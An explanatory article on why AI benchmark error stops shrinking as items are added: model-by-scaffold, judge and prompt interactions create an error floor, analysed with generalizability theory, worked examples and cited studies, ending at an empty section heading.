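# When more benchmark items do not reduce error: how models interact with testing conditions

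## Benchmark scores, items and testing conditions

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Each question or task is called an item, such as a multiple-choice chemistry problem or a piece of software with a bug to repair. The evaluator runs a model on every item, marks each answer and averages the marks to get the benchmark score. Companies and leaderboards usually rank models by these scores.

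The score also depends on the evaluator's choice of prompt wording, the software through which the model acts, the time limit and the marking method. A choice that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the differences between models unchanged, but one that helps some models and hurts others can change which model scores higher. The error bars that evaluators usually report do not account for this.

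### The standard error and what it covers

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right. Another hundred items of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score, perhaps 66 or 73. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation, and the usual formula for it is

SE = s / √n_i

where s is the standard deviation of the marks on individual items and n_i is the number of items. For right-or-wrong marks s equals √(p(1 − p)), with p the share of correct answers. Here that is about 0.46, so the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, in this case from 61 to 79. If evaluators drew fresh items and built such an interval many times over, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the model's true average on items of this kind.

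The formula contains a square root because the variances of independent quantities add, and a standard deviation is the square root of a variance. The sum of n_i marks therefore has variance n_i × s². Dividing the sum by n_i to get an average divides the variance by n_i squared, which leaves s² / n_i, and the square root of that is the formula above. Less formally, lucky and unlucky items offset each other more completely as the number of items grows. In the example, four hundred items would reduce the error to 2.3 points and ten thousand to just under half a point. Under the formula, the error approaches zero as more items are added.

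Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the treatment that much present practice follows. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, asked evaluators to think of a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items, and to print a standard error beside every score. The paper splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(score) = (variance between items + average run-to-run variance) / n_i

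The variance between items arises because a model finds some items easier than others, so its score depends on which items are drawn. The run-to-run variance arises because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same item correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. An evaluator can reduce the run-to-run variance by asking each item several times. In Miller's worked example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking every item twice removes a third of the total variance, and no amount of repetition removes more than two thirds. Adding new items reduces both kinds of variance, which is why it looks like the best remedy for a noisy score.

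Miller recommends comparing two models by giving both the same items and analysing the difference in their scores item by item. An item that is hard for every model then lowers both scores, and the effect cancels out in the difference. This helps more when the same items tend to be hard for both models. If the two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

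The formula has known weaknesses even when used as intended. It assumes that items are independent, but Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the formula's estimate. It also relies on the Central Limit Theorem, the result that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The formula gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the exact items.

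These points all concern items. Miller's formula has terms for the sampling of items and for run-to-run noise, but none for the scaffold, the judge or the prompt, and evaluators have mostly not added one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that measured how much of the variance in its scores came from prompt wording or from interactions.

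### The conditions an evaluator fixes

A condition is a test setting that could reasonably have been different. Some conditions appear in a methods section, but many are defaults in the code, and the person who ran the test may never have thought of them as choices.

For models that act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, the most conspicuous testing condition is the scaffold, also called a harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software that tracks the state of the work, gives the model its tools and turns the model's output into actions. The scaffold also determines how much of the earlier conversation the model can see, what it sees when a command fails, and when to retry or give up. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that one scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run after the model repeats the same failing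 action several times. Another, PI, sets no default time limit on the commands a model issues, and 34 runs hung because a final command never returned. A model will therefore do worse under OpenHands if it tends to repeat malformed commands, and worse under PI if it does not set its own time limits. Hardy and colleagues call a model together with its scaffold a system, and whether an evaluation should rank models or systems depends on what its readers will use it for.

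A judge is the model or person that scores a model's answers. Multiple-choice tests and coding tests that run the submitted program can be scored without one. Essays, medical notes and refusals of dangerous requests usually need one. Judges differ in how strictly they score and in what kinds of answers they prefer.

Prompt wording varies even on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Each library used a different prompt template: one with an instruction to think step by step, one with an instruction to end with a line in a prescribed form, one with both, and one with only a request for a letter. Their default settings for randomness in the model's output ranged from none to the full normal amount. When Epoch AI tried different prompts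 and randomness settings on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions that spread could have been due to chance.

The answer format includes the prescribed last line and whether the model picks from options or writes freely. A program typically searches the response for the answer, so it may mark a response wrong if the right letter appears in an unexpected form.

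Reasoning effort, the amount of working-out a model does before it answers, can be adjusted on many current models, as can limits on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), time and steps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a model with exactly the same instructions for checking clinical notes under two budgets. The model scored 0.546 with no reasoning and a short cap on its answers, and 0.669 with high reasoning effort and a cap of 12,000 tokens. Because effort and cap changed together, the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone. Effort is also hard to hold constant across models. Li and colleagues requested "high" effort everywhere but warned that the same label may not produce the same amount of thinking in different scaffolds.

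Even the company that hosts a model can affect its benchmark score. Epoch AI reports that one open model needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA-Diamond properly, and that several hosts cut it off sooner.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a group of governments, recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals with every result and record the model version, host, prompt templates and scoring settings. That record lets others repeat the test, but it doesn't show how much the result would have changed if the evaluator had made different choices.

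### Main effects and interactions

Testing conditions can change scores in two ways, and an invented example shows the difference. Two models, A and B, are tested on the same benchmark under two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| Average | 67 | 63 | 65 |

The two models average 67 under scaffold 1 and 63 under scaffold 2, so scaffold 1 is easier overall. This 4-point gap is the scaffold's main effect, the shift a condition gives to all models alike. The effect is +2 for scaffold 1 and −2 for scaffold 2, relative to the overall average of 65.

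If the main effect were all there was, both models would score 67 under scaffold 1 and 63 under scaffold 2, since their own averages are equal. They do not. Model A scores 3 points more than that under scaffold 1 and 3 points less under scaffold 2, and model B does the reverse. These leftovers are the model-by-condition interaction, the part of a model's score under a condition that its own average and the condition's main effect do not explain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, compute it for each cell of such a table as

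interaction = cell − row average − column average + overall average

which for model A under scaffold 1 is 70 − 65 − 67 + 65 = 3.

The scaffold's main effect cancels when both models run under the same scaffold, just as an item's difficulty cancels in a paired comparison, but the interaction remains. It counts twice in the gap between the models, because the scaffold that raises A's score by 3 points lowers B's by 3. An evaluator who used only scaffold 1 would report that A wins by 6 points, while one who used only scaffold 2 would report that B wins by 6, though neither would have made a mistake in the ordinary sense. If A were 20 points better than B on average, the same interaction would make its lead 26 points under scaffold 1 and 14 under scaffold 2, and both evaluators would report that A wins. Interactions therefore matter most when models have similar average scores, and those are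 often the models people most want to tell apart.

An evaluator can see any of this only with a crossed design, in which every model answers every item under every condition. Suppose the evaluator had tested A only under scaffold 1 and B only under scaffold 2, as happens when each company reports results from its own software. A would lead by 70 to 66, entirely because of the easier scaffold. If the evaluator had instead tested A only under scaffold 2 and B only under scaffold 1, B would lead by 64 to 60 for the same reason.

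Li and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, using two scaffolds. With OpenHands, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT 31. With PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38. The interaction is about 9.5 percentage points in each cell, three times the size of the one in the invented table above. With only 63 tasks, Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands may be luck, because its standard error is roughly 9 points if the four scores are treated as independent. The gap between the models changes by 38 points from one scaffold to the other, with a standard error of about 12 points under the same assumption, so luck is a poor explanation for that change. Li and colleagues chose this pair of scaffolds because the reversal was especially clear, so it should not be taken as typical.

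Averaging over models can also hide an interaction between models and testing conditions. In a test of compliance with banking rules, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that five scaffolds had similar results when the researchers pooled the models, with 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. Yet one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant model under one scaffold and the least compliant under another. The test for an interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, which is only suggestive.

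Each interaction figure describes a model relative to the others in the table. When *Harness-Bench* (2026) dropped one model from its set of ten, the interaction for a different model in one scaffold fell from 4.62 points to 1.92, although neither that model nor the scaffold had changed. A published interaction figure therefore does not apply unchanged to a new set of models.

Suppose that each score for models A and B in the invented table came from 1,000 right-or-wrong items. Under scaffold 1, A leads by 6 points, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10. Under scaffold 2, B leads by 6 points, with an interval almost exactly as wide. Both differences are statistically significant, but they are in opposite directions. An evaluator who has only used scaffold 1 and wants to be surer that A is better would naturally think of making the benchmark longer. What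 would that evaluator learn from a thousand more items under scaffold 1?

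## Why the error stops shrinking

Running a thousand more items under scaffold 1 would give the evaluator a more precise estimate of A's lead over B under that scaffold. In the invented table that lead is 6 points, so the estimate would settle closer to 6. If the evaluator wants to know which model is better in general, the right answer is 0, because the models are level when averaged over the two scaffolds. The longer benchmark would narrow the interval around 6, but the estimate would still be about 6 points too high.

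An evaluator who has used only scaffold 1 can't know how large the interaction is for this pair of models. But we can work out how large such errors typically are, and how they change with the number of items and conditions.

### A score as a sum of effects

The smallest piece of data in a benchmark is one model's mark on one item under one condition. Here a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer 100, so averages are percentages. In *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 teaching module for people who build educational tests, Brennan writes such a mark as an overall average plus seven effects. Brennan's example uses students, essay prompts and raters, which the table below replaces with models, items and conditions. The last column shows what happens to each effect when the evaluator subtracts model B's mark from model A's on the same item under the same condition.

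| Effect | Meaning | In A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How far the model's true average lies above or below that of other models | Stays |
| Item | How easy the item is for all models | Cancels |
| Condition | The condition's main effect | Cancels |
| Item by condition | How much the condition eases or hardens this item for all models | Cancels |
| Model by item | The model's particular strength or weakness on this item | Stays |
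| Model by condition | The model's particular strength or weakness under this condition | Stays |
| Remainder | Whatever is peculiar to this model on this item under this condition, plus run-to-run noise | Stays |

Only effects that are the same for every model cancel when models are compared, and they cancel however large they are. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a judge who awards 4s and 5s where another awards 2s and 3s. If both judges put the models in the same order, replacing one judge with the other changes every score but leaves the ranking the same.

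The evaluator wants to know the model effects. Any other effects that remain after subtracting one model's score from another's are errors in the comparison, and together they make up the relative error. If the evaluator instead needs the level of a single score, for example to check whether a model passes a threshold of 80%, there is no second score to subtract, so the item, condition and item-by-condition effects also count as errors. The total is the absolute error. In Brennan's example, with three prompts and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12.

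### The error formula

Statisticians call the variance of each kind of effect a variance component. V_m is the variance of the model effects, V_mi of the model-by-item effects, V_mc of the model-by-condition effects, and V_e of the remainder.

Suppose every model answers all n_i items under all n_c conditions, and the evaluator averages each model's n_i × n_c marks. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so how much each source of error shrinks depends on how many independent values from that source the average contains.

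Model A has one model-by-item effect for each item. That effect is the same under every condition, so running the item again under another scaffold does not produce a new one. The average contains n_i of these effects, and their contribution to its variance is V_mi/n_i. In the same way, model A has one model-by-condition effect for each condition, and it is the same on every item. The average contains only n_c of these, whatever the length of the benchmark, and they contribute V_mc/n_c. The remainder is new for every mark, so it contributes V_e/(n_i × n_c). The sum is the relative error variance of a model's score:

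E = V_mi / n_i + V_mc / n_c + V_e / (n_i × n_c)

The difference between two models contains two such errors. Its variance is therefore 2E, its standard error is √(2E), and the gap that would just reach significance at the 5% level is

detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2E)

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the same expression to benchmarks that language models score, with judges as the conditions. A second summary, reliability, is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between models:

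reliability = V_m / (V_m + E)

The educational literature calls this measure the generalizability coefficient. It runs from 0 to 1, and many testers treat 0.8 as the minimum acceptable value.

The number of items appears below V_mi and V_e but not below V_mc. As n_i goes to infinity, the first and last terms of E vanish and the middle one stays where it was:

error floor = V_mc / n_c

reliability ceiling = V_m / (V_m + V_mc / n_c)

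Hardy and colleagues state this as a proposition about scaffolds. They prove it by noting that more tasks shrink only the terms that have the number of tasks in the denominator, so the other terms remain. Repeated runs don't lower the floor either. Anand separates run-to-run noise from the rest of the remainder and divides it by the number of runs, but that noise is part of V_e, which extra items already reduce.

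The same formula applies to scaffolds, judges and prompts. When an evaluation varies two of them, each has its own interaction term with its own count, so adding judges leaves the scaffold term unchanged. Hardy and colleagues also treat the benchmark as something that could have been different. A model may happen to suit the way one benchmark builds and grades its tasks, and adding more tasks from that benchmark will not average the advantage away. Their floor for a leaderboard that pools several benchmarks therefore has terms for model by benchmark, model by scaffold, and model by benchmark by scaffold.

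### A worked example

Let V_m = 36, V_mi = 600, V_mc = 9 and V_e = 1,000, all in squared percentage points. The models' true averages then have a standard deviation of 6 points, and a typical model-by-condition effect is 3 points, the same size as in the invented table for A and B. The model-by-item effects and the remainder are much larger, at about 24 and 32 points, as expected when each mark is either 0 or 100.

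With one testing condition, the formula becomes E = 1,600/n_i + 9. For 100 items, E is 16 + 9 = 25, and the detectable difference is 1.96 × √50, or 13.9 points.

| Conditions | Items | E | Detectable difference (points) | Reliability | Share of E due to V_mc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 13.9 | 0.59 | 36% |
| 1 | 400 | 13 | 10.0 | 0.73 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,600 | 10 | 8.8 | 0.78 | 90% |
| 1 | Infinitely many | 9 | 8.3 | 0.80 | 100% |
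| 4 | 100 | 10.75 | 9.1 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 4 | 400 | 4.375 | 5.8 | 0.89 | 51% |

Without the interaction, every fourfold increase in items would halve the detectable difference, and 1,600 items would bring it down to 2.8 points. With the interaction, the detectable difference at 1,600 items is 8.8 points, and infinitely many items would lower it only to 8.3. If these models' true averages follow a bell curve, about two thirds of all pairs differ by less than 8.3 points, so a benchmark run under one condition would usually fail to separate them, however many items it had.

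Testing under four conditions instead of one lowers the floor on error variance from 9 to 2.25. Giving each model 100 items under four conditions produces 400 marks per model, the same number as 400 items under one condition, but the error variance is 10.75 instead of 13. The difference is larger with 1,600 marks per model, where the error variance is 4.375 under four conditions and 10 under one.

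For a fixed number of marks, adding conditions can increase the error. If V_mc were 1 instead of 9, 400 items under one condition would give E = 5, while 100 items under four conditions would give E = 8.75. At 400 marks, the two designs have the same error when V_mc is 6. Dividing a budget well therefore requires estimating the components and accounting for the cost of setting up another condition.

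### A small share of the variance can be most of the error

Studies that split up the variance of benchmark scores often report each component as a percentage of the total. In the example, the components that matter for comparing models add up to 36 + 9 + 600 + 1,000 = 1,645, and V_mc is about half a percent of that. A reader might conclude that the choice of scaffold matters little and that the money should go into more items, since V_mi is 67 times as large as V_mc.

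V_mc makes up half a percent of the variance in a single mark, but evaluators rank models by averages over hundreds or thousands of marks, and averaging does not shrink the components equally. At 1,600 items under one condition, V_mi contributes 600/1,600 = 0.375 to the error variance and V_e contributes 0.625. V_mc still contributes all of its 9, or 90% of the total.

Under one condition, the interaction between model and condition is the larger part of the error when a benchmark has more than (V_mi + V_e)/V_mc items. In the example, that threshold is 1,600/9, or about 178 items. With n_c conditions, the threshold is (n_c × V_mi + V_e)/V_mc, which is about 378 items for four conditions.

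It is better to compare V_mc with V_m than with the total, because neither V_mc nor V_m shrinks as the benchmark grows. Here V_mc is 9 and V_m is 36, so the ceiling is 36/45, or 0.80. If the evaluator kept only models of similar strength, so that V_m fell to 4, the ceiling would drop to 4/13, or 0.31, even though the scaffolds had not changed. The floor on the detectable difference would still be 8.3 points, because it does not depend on V_m.

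This is one reason Anand reports detectable differences first and reliability second. The other is that V_m is hard to estimate, because a study contains many thousands of marks but only a few dozen models. In Anand's data, the uncertainty was about 7% either way for the detectable difference and more than 100% for V_m.

### Where the result comes from

The algebra comes from generalizability theory, which is more than fifty years old. Before it, educational testers used classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. The Spearman–Brown formula from classical test theory predicts the reliability of a longer test by assuming that all of the error shrinks as the test grows. Generalizability theory instead splits the error by source. Brennan calls *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) the theory's first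 comprehensive treatment. Both Anand and Hardy et al. cite that book and Brennan's 2001 textbook.

An exercise in Brennan's module has the same structure as the benchmark problem. Students write essays on three prompts, two raters mark them, and the reliability is 0.74. If the tester doubles the number of prompts, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.85. Generalizability theory predicts 0.82, because the student-by-rater variance of 0.04 is still averaged over only two raters. As the number of prompts grows, the Spearman–Brown prediction approaches 1, but the generalizability prediction can't exceed 0.25/(0.25 + 0.02), or about 0.93.

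In the early 1990s several American states were trying out performance tests, in which a child might run an experiment to find the most absorbent of three paper towels and a trained rater would score the work. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed three sets of school data and two from the US military, where examiners had watched Navy machinists and Marine Corps riflemen at work. The raters agreed well, although many people had worried that they wouldn't, and every variance component that involved raters was zero or negligible apart from the residual. But people who did well on one task often did badly on another. This person-by-task variation made up 82% of the total variance in one science test, 49% in a mathematics test, 48% in a statewide science test, 60% in the Navy data and 55% in the Marine Corps data.

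With one task and one rater, the first science test had a reliability of 0.15, which implies that differences between students made up about 15% of the variance. Adding raters would barely have helped, because another 82% came from error that more raters would not reduce. Even with infinitely many raters, reliability would have been roughly 15/(15 + 82), or still about 0.15. Adding tasks would have raised it, and Shavelson and colleagues calculated that the test needed about 23 tasks to reach 0.80. The other four tests needed between 8 and 35.

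Raters were plentiful and tasks scarce in that study, the reverse of what is usual in AI evaluation. The error floor depends on whichever count stays small. The finding that one rater was enough doesn't carry over to language-model judges, because it came from human raters whom the testers had trained to apply the same standard.

The 82% later proved open to another interpretation. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up, addressed an objection from Cronbach and three colleagues that students usually did each task on a single occasion, so nobody could tell a student's weakness on a task from a bad day with it. The 1993 report already contained a hint of this. Among 26 students who did two tasks in both May and October, stable person-by-task differences made up 32% of the variance, and differences that changed with the occasion made up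 59%.

When a study includes only one condition of some kind, that condition's interactions are mixed up with other effects, and the estimates of error and reliability are biased. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this "the problem of one". Under a single scaffold, a model's particular advantage with that scaffold is the same on every item, so it can't be distinguished from ability, and an evaluator can run a benchmark for years without noticing the floor. In the worked example, the variance between models would appear to be 36 + 9 = 45. At 1,600 items the evaluator would calculate a reliability of 45/46, or 0.98, when the true figure is 0.78. Only a pilot study with more than one condition could reveal the difference.

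Psychologists had the same problem, which gave them too many false positives. An experiment on memory for words uses a sample of people and a sample of words. Researchers usually averaged over the words and tested whether the result held across people, as if the chosen words were the whole language. Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Recruiting more people makes the averages for the chosen words more precise, but it adds no new words. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) reports simulations in which the usual tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. The benchmark example is about as bad, and adding items makes it worse. If all items are run under one condition, an evaluator who calculates the standard error from items alone would declare two equally good models different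 12% of the time with 100 items and 54% of the time with 1,600, instead of the intended 5%.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, credit Clark with a profound effect on how people analysed language and memory experiments. But the lesson did not spread to all of psychology. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, write that researchers still ignore one of their two samples all too often. They cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people or objects for them to respond to.

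In *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, the same three psychologists (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) had worked out what this means for a planned study's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. When all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants typically raises power only to a limit below 1, possibly far below, which depends on the sample of stimuli. Most researchers assume that power approaches 1 if they recruit enough participants. The 2016 review adds that the variance due to participants affects only how fast power approaches its limit.

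The benchmark example behaves in the same way. Suppose one model is truly 6 points better than another, and the evaluator knows the variance components and uses the correct standard error. With one testing condition, the chance of a significant result is 14% with 100 items and 27% with 1,600, and it cannot exceed 29% however many items are added. With four conditions, the limit is 81%.

### What the formula assumes

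The derivation treats the conditions in a test as independent draws from a population of conditions that the evaluator could have used. In practice, evaluators rarely draw scaffolds or judges at random. They use the scaffold they already have or the judge they can afford. If that choice is unrelated to the models being tested, the formula is probably a fair approximation. But if a company picks the scaffold in which its own model does best, that model's interaction effect no longer averages zero, and the comparison is biased. A variance formula can't measure or correct this bias.

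Independence can also fail because conditions resemble one another. Anand tested five open-weight judges and found that, after adjusting for differences in how they used the scale, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Suppose that half of V_mc in the example comes from differences between families of judges, and that all four judges come from one family. They share the between-family half, so only the other half averages out. The interaction term becomes 4.5 + 4.5/4 = 5.6 instead of 2.25, which is about what 1.6 independent judges would give. Adding more judges from that family would never bring the term below 4.5. The practical benefit of mixing families is less clear, since Anand found that it did not reduce the number of judges needed.

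Using a single V_mc also assumes that all models are equally sensitive to conditions. If some have an interaction variance of 1 and others 17, the average may still be 9, but the floor differs from pair to pair. The smallest detectable difference under one condition is 2.8 points for two models with a variance of 1, and 11.4 points for two with a variance of 17. The formula gives 8.3 for every pair, which is right only when one model has the low variance and the other the high. The formula can also overstate the floor for similar models. Two versions of the same model may well gain and lose points under the same scaffolds, in which case part of the interaction cancels like a main effect. If their interaction effects have a correlation of 0.5, the floor for that pair falls from 8.3 to 5.9 points.

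Percentages are also a problem because a model that scores 97% has little room to gain from a better scaffold. Variance components from a benchmark of medium difficulty therefore shouldn't be applied to one that models have nearly solved. Hardy and colleagues avoid much of this problem by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, which has no upper or lower limit. The error formula keeps the same form on that scale, but its numbers are no longer in percentage points.

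All of this assumes a crossed design. If each model runs under a different condition, the conditions' main effects no longer cancel, and the floor rises to V_mc plus the variance of those main effects.

The error has a floor because the evaluator uses the same few conditions on every item. A different departure from crossing removes this floor by giving each item its own randomly drawn prompt wording, which all the models share. Every new item then adds a new condition, and the error variance becomes (V_mi + V_mc + V_e)/n_i. In the example, this lowers the error variance from 25 to 16.1 for 100 items and from 10 to 1.0 for 1,600 items. Brennan gives a small case in which different raters mark each essay prompt and the relative error variance falls from 0.09 to 0.077. Judd and colleagues recommend designs of this kind when it isn't feasible for participants to respond to many stimuli. The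 method needs a large supply of conditions, which a program can produce for prompt wordings but not for scaffolds. The evaluator also can't estimate V_mc separately, because no condition appears with more than one item.

Finally, V_mc counts as error only if the evaluator wants a conclusion that holds beyond the conditions tested. One investigator in Brennan's module intends to use the same three essay prompts every time. For that investigator, a student's particular strength on those prompts is part of what the test should measure, so the same data give a reliability of 0.88 instead of 0.74. However, the result does not show how the students would do on other prompts.

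## Deciding what the result is meant to show

Brennan's essay example shows that the same marks can be more or less reliable depending on the claim they have to support. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook chapter for test developers, says the decision about what counts as error is "emphatically under the control of the investigator".

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide opened for public comment in January 2026, includes defining objectives in its first group of practices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they pick a benchmark. To calculate the error, an evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about a model or a system, whether it is about a difference or a level, and whether it extends to untested conditions.

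### A model or a system

A company choosing between two coding agents, each sold with its own scaffold, wants to know which will solve more of its tasks. If one model does well because it suits its scaffold, the company still benefits, so that fit is part of what the test should measure. For a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produced a better model, the fit is error, because the researcher needs the part of the score that would remain with a different scaffold.

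To put numbers on this, the running example needs three more components, again in squared percentage points: V_i = 500 for items, V_c = 16 for the main effects of conditions and V_ic = 100 for item by condition. When the object is a system, differences between scaffolds and the fit between model and scaffold both count as real differences, so the signal is V_m + V_c + V_mc = 61. Hardy and colleagues give the corresponding error variance, which in this notation is

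system error variance = (V_mi + V_ic + V_e) / n_i

V_ic appears because an item can be easy under one scaffold and hard under another, and this difference no longer cancels when the two systems use different scaffolds. Every term is divided by the number of items, so the error keeps shrinking toward zero as items are added. Going from 100 to 1,600 items raises reliability from 0.78 to 0.98 for systems, and from 0.59 to 0.78 for models tested under one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real leaderboards, which ranked systems much more reliably than models.

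The choice can also change the practical answer. In the Terminal-Bench comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 34.5 of the 63 tasks across the two scaffolds and Claude Opus 5 solved 27.5, which favours GPT. But a buyer who can pair either model with either scaffold would compare each model's best result, and these are practically tied, at 38 tasks for GPT in PI and 36 for Claude in OpenHands.

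In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that people read the same agent score as a fact about a model, a sign of progress in the field and a guide to deployment. They argue that only the deployment reading is well defined when the score comes from a single undisclosed harness.

The boundary between model and system is partly a convention. Hardy and colleagues follow their main dataset in treating the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two different models, so differences due to effort count as signal in their figures. Someone who regards effort as a setting the user can change would treat it as a testing condition.

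### A comparison or a level

Many decisions depend on whether one model's score passes a fixed threshold, such as a minimum for deployment or a capability level that triggers extra safeguards. An unusually easy set of items or a generous scaffold can raise the score past that threshold, even if it would have raised every other model's score by the same amount.

The absolute error therefore adds the item, condition and item-by-condition effects to the relative error. Averaging divides V_i by n_i, V_c by n_c and V_ic by n_i × n_c, which gives

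absolute error variance = (V_i + V_mi)/n_i + (V_c + V_mc)/n_c + (V_ic + V_e)/(n_i × n_c)

Its floor is (V_c + V_mc)/n_c, which is 25 in the example with one condition, compared with 9 for the relative error.

Suppose a model must average at least 60% across scaffolds to pass, and it scores 66% on 1,600 items under one scaffold. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 64 to 68, entirely above 60%. If the evaluator knows all the variance components and includes them, the interval runs from 56 to 76, so the evaluator can't conclude that the model passes. An average of 66% over four scaffolds would give an interval from 61 to 71, which is just narrow enough to conclude that it does.

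The same main effects influence comparisons between publications that used different scaffolds. In those comparisons, the smallest gap detectable with unlimited items rises from 8.3 to 13.9 points.

The distinction between comparisons and levels also affects how to read claims that the scaffold matters more than the model. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, and ran each combination twice. The minimal scaffold could not retry failed actions. The improved one added retries and compressed the context, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

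| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the variance across harnesses, averaged over models, was 18.5, or 7.8 times the variance across models. About 16.7 of that 18.5 is the harnesses' main effect, which cancels when models share a harness. This effect matters a great deal for absolute scores, since moving from the minimal to the full harness added 10 points on average. The ranking of models depends on the interaction between model and harness, about 1.8, and the variance between the models' averages, about 0.6. The interaction is larger, but with only 100 tasks, chance alone could produce differences of either size.

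### A sample of conditions or all of them

A bank has approved five scaffolds and will not use any others. It wants to know which of two models does better on average over those five. If it tests both models under all five, it observes every model-by-condition effect that enters the average, so the choice of scaffolds adds no random error and the floor on the error disappears.

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* calls conditions fixed when every repetition of the test would use the same ones, and random when a repetition could use others. Fixing the conditions moves V_mc/n_c out of the error and into the signal. As *Reliability in Educational Measurement* explains, the reliability coefficient rises because the claim has become narrower. In the running example, an evaluator would calculate a reliability of 0.98 from 1,600 items under one scaffold. That figure is correct for a claim about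 that scaffold alone, and is a mistake only if the evaluator uses it to claim that one model is better in general.

Between these cases lies an evaluator who can test some of the conditions on a limited list. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, who helped to develop generalizability theory, assumed an unlimited number of conditions but noted that their argument adapts easily to a finite one. If the list has N_c conditions and the evaluator draws n_c of them at random, the interaction contributes

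(V_mc / n_c) × (1 − n_c/N_c)

to the error variance. The factor on the right is the share of the list that remains untested. V_mc is now the variance among the conditions on the list, calculated with N_c − 1 in the denominator.

| Scaffolds tested | Error floor, unlimited scaffolds | Error floor, five scaffolds in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0 |

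With one scaffold tested the short list makes little difference. With four tested, it lowers the smallest detectable gap from 4.2 points to 1.9.

The factor helps only if the list is closed, and lists of scaffolds usually aren't. Developers release new versions frequently, so a bank that installs next month's update will be using a condition it has not tested. The formula also assumes that the tested scaffolds were chosen at random. An evaluator who tests the four that were easiest to install can't assume that the fifth resembles them.

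Even a complete list of testing conditions does not settle how to weight them. In the invented table from the first section, models A and B had the same average when the two scaffolds counted equally. That result is correct for a user who splits work evenly between the scaffolds. For a user who runs 90% of their work on scaffold 1, the correct averages are 69.0 for A and 64.2 for B.

Prompt wording is the clearest example of a testing condition whose variants nobody could list in full. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that every benchmark score presupposes a theory of what capability is. In the theories they test, a model's capability is its average performance over all the natural ways of phrasing a question, and the effects of phrasing average to zero over that set. A benchmark usually has only one hand-written phrasing of each question. The effects of these phrasings may average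 out over many items, but the effect of a template that surrounds every question does not.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* notes that people take a score to apply to other wordings, other task formats and the settings in which they will use the model. Even a random sample of conditions may not support this, because an evaluator can sample only from available conditions, which may differ from those in actual use.

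### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

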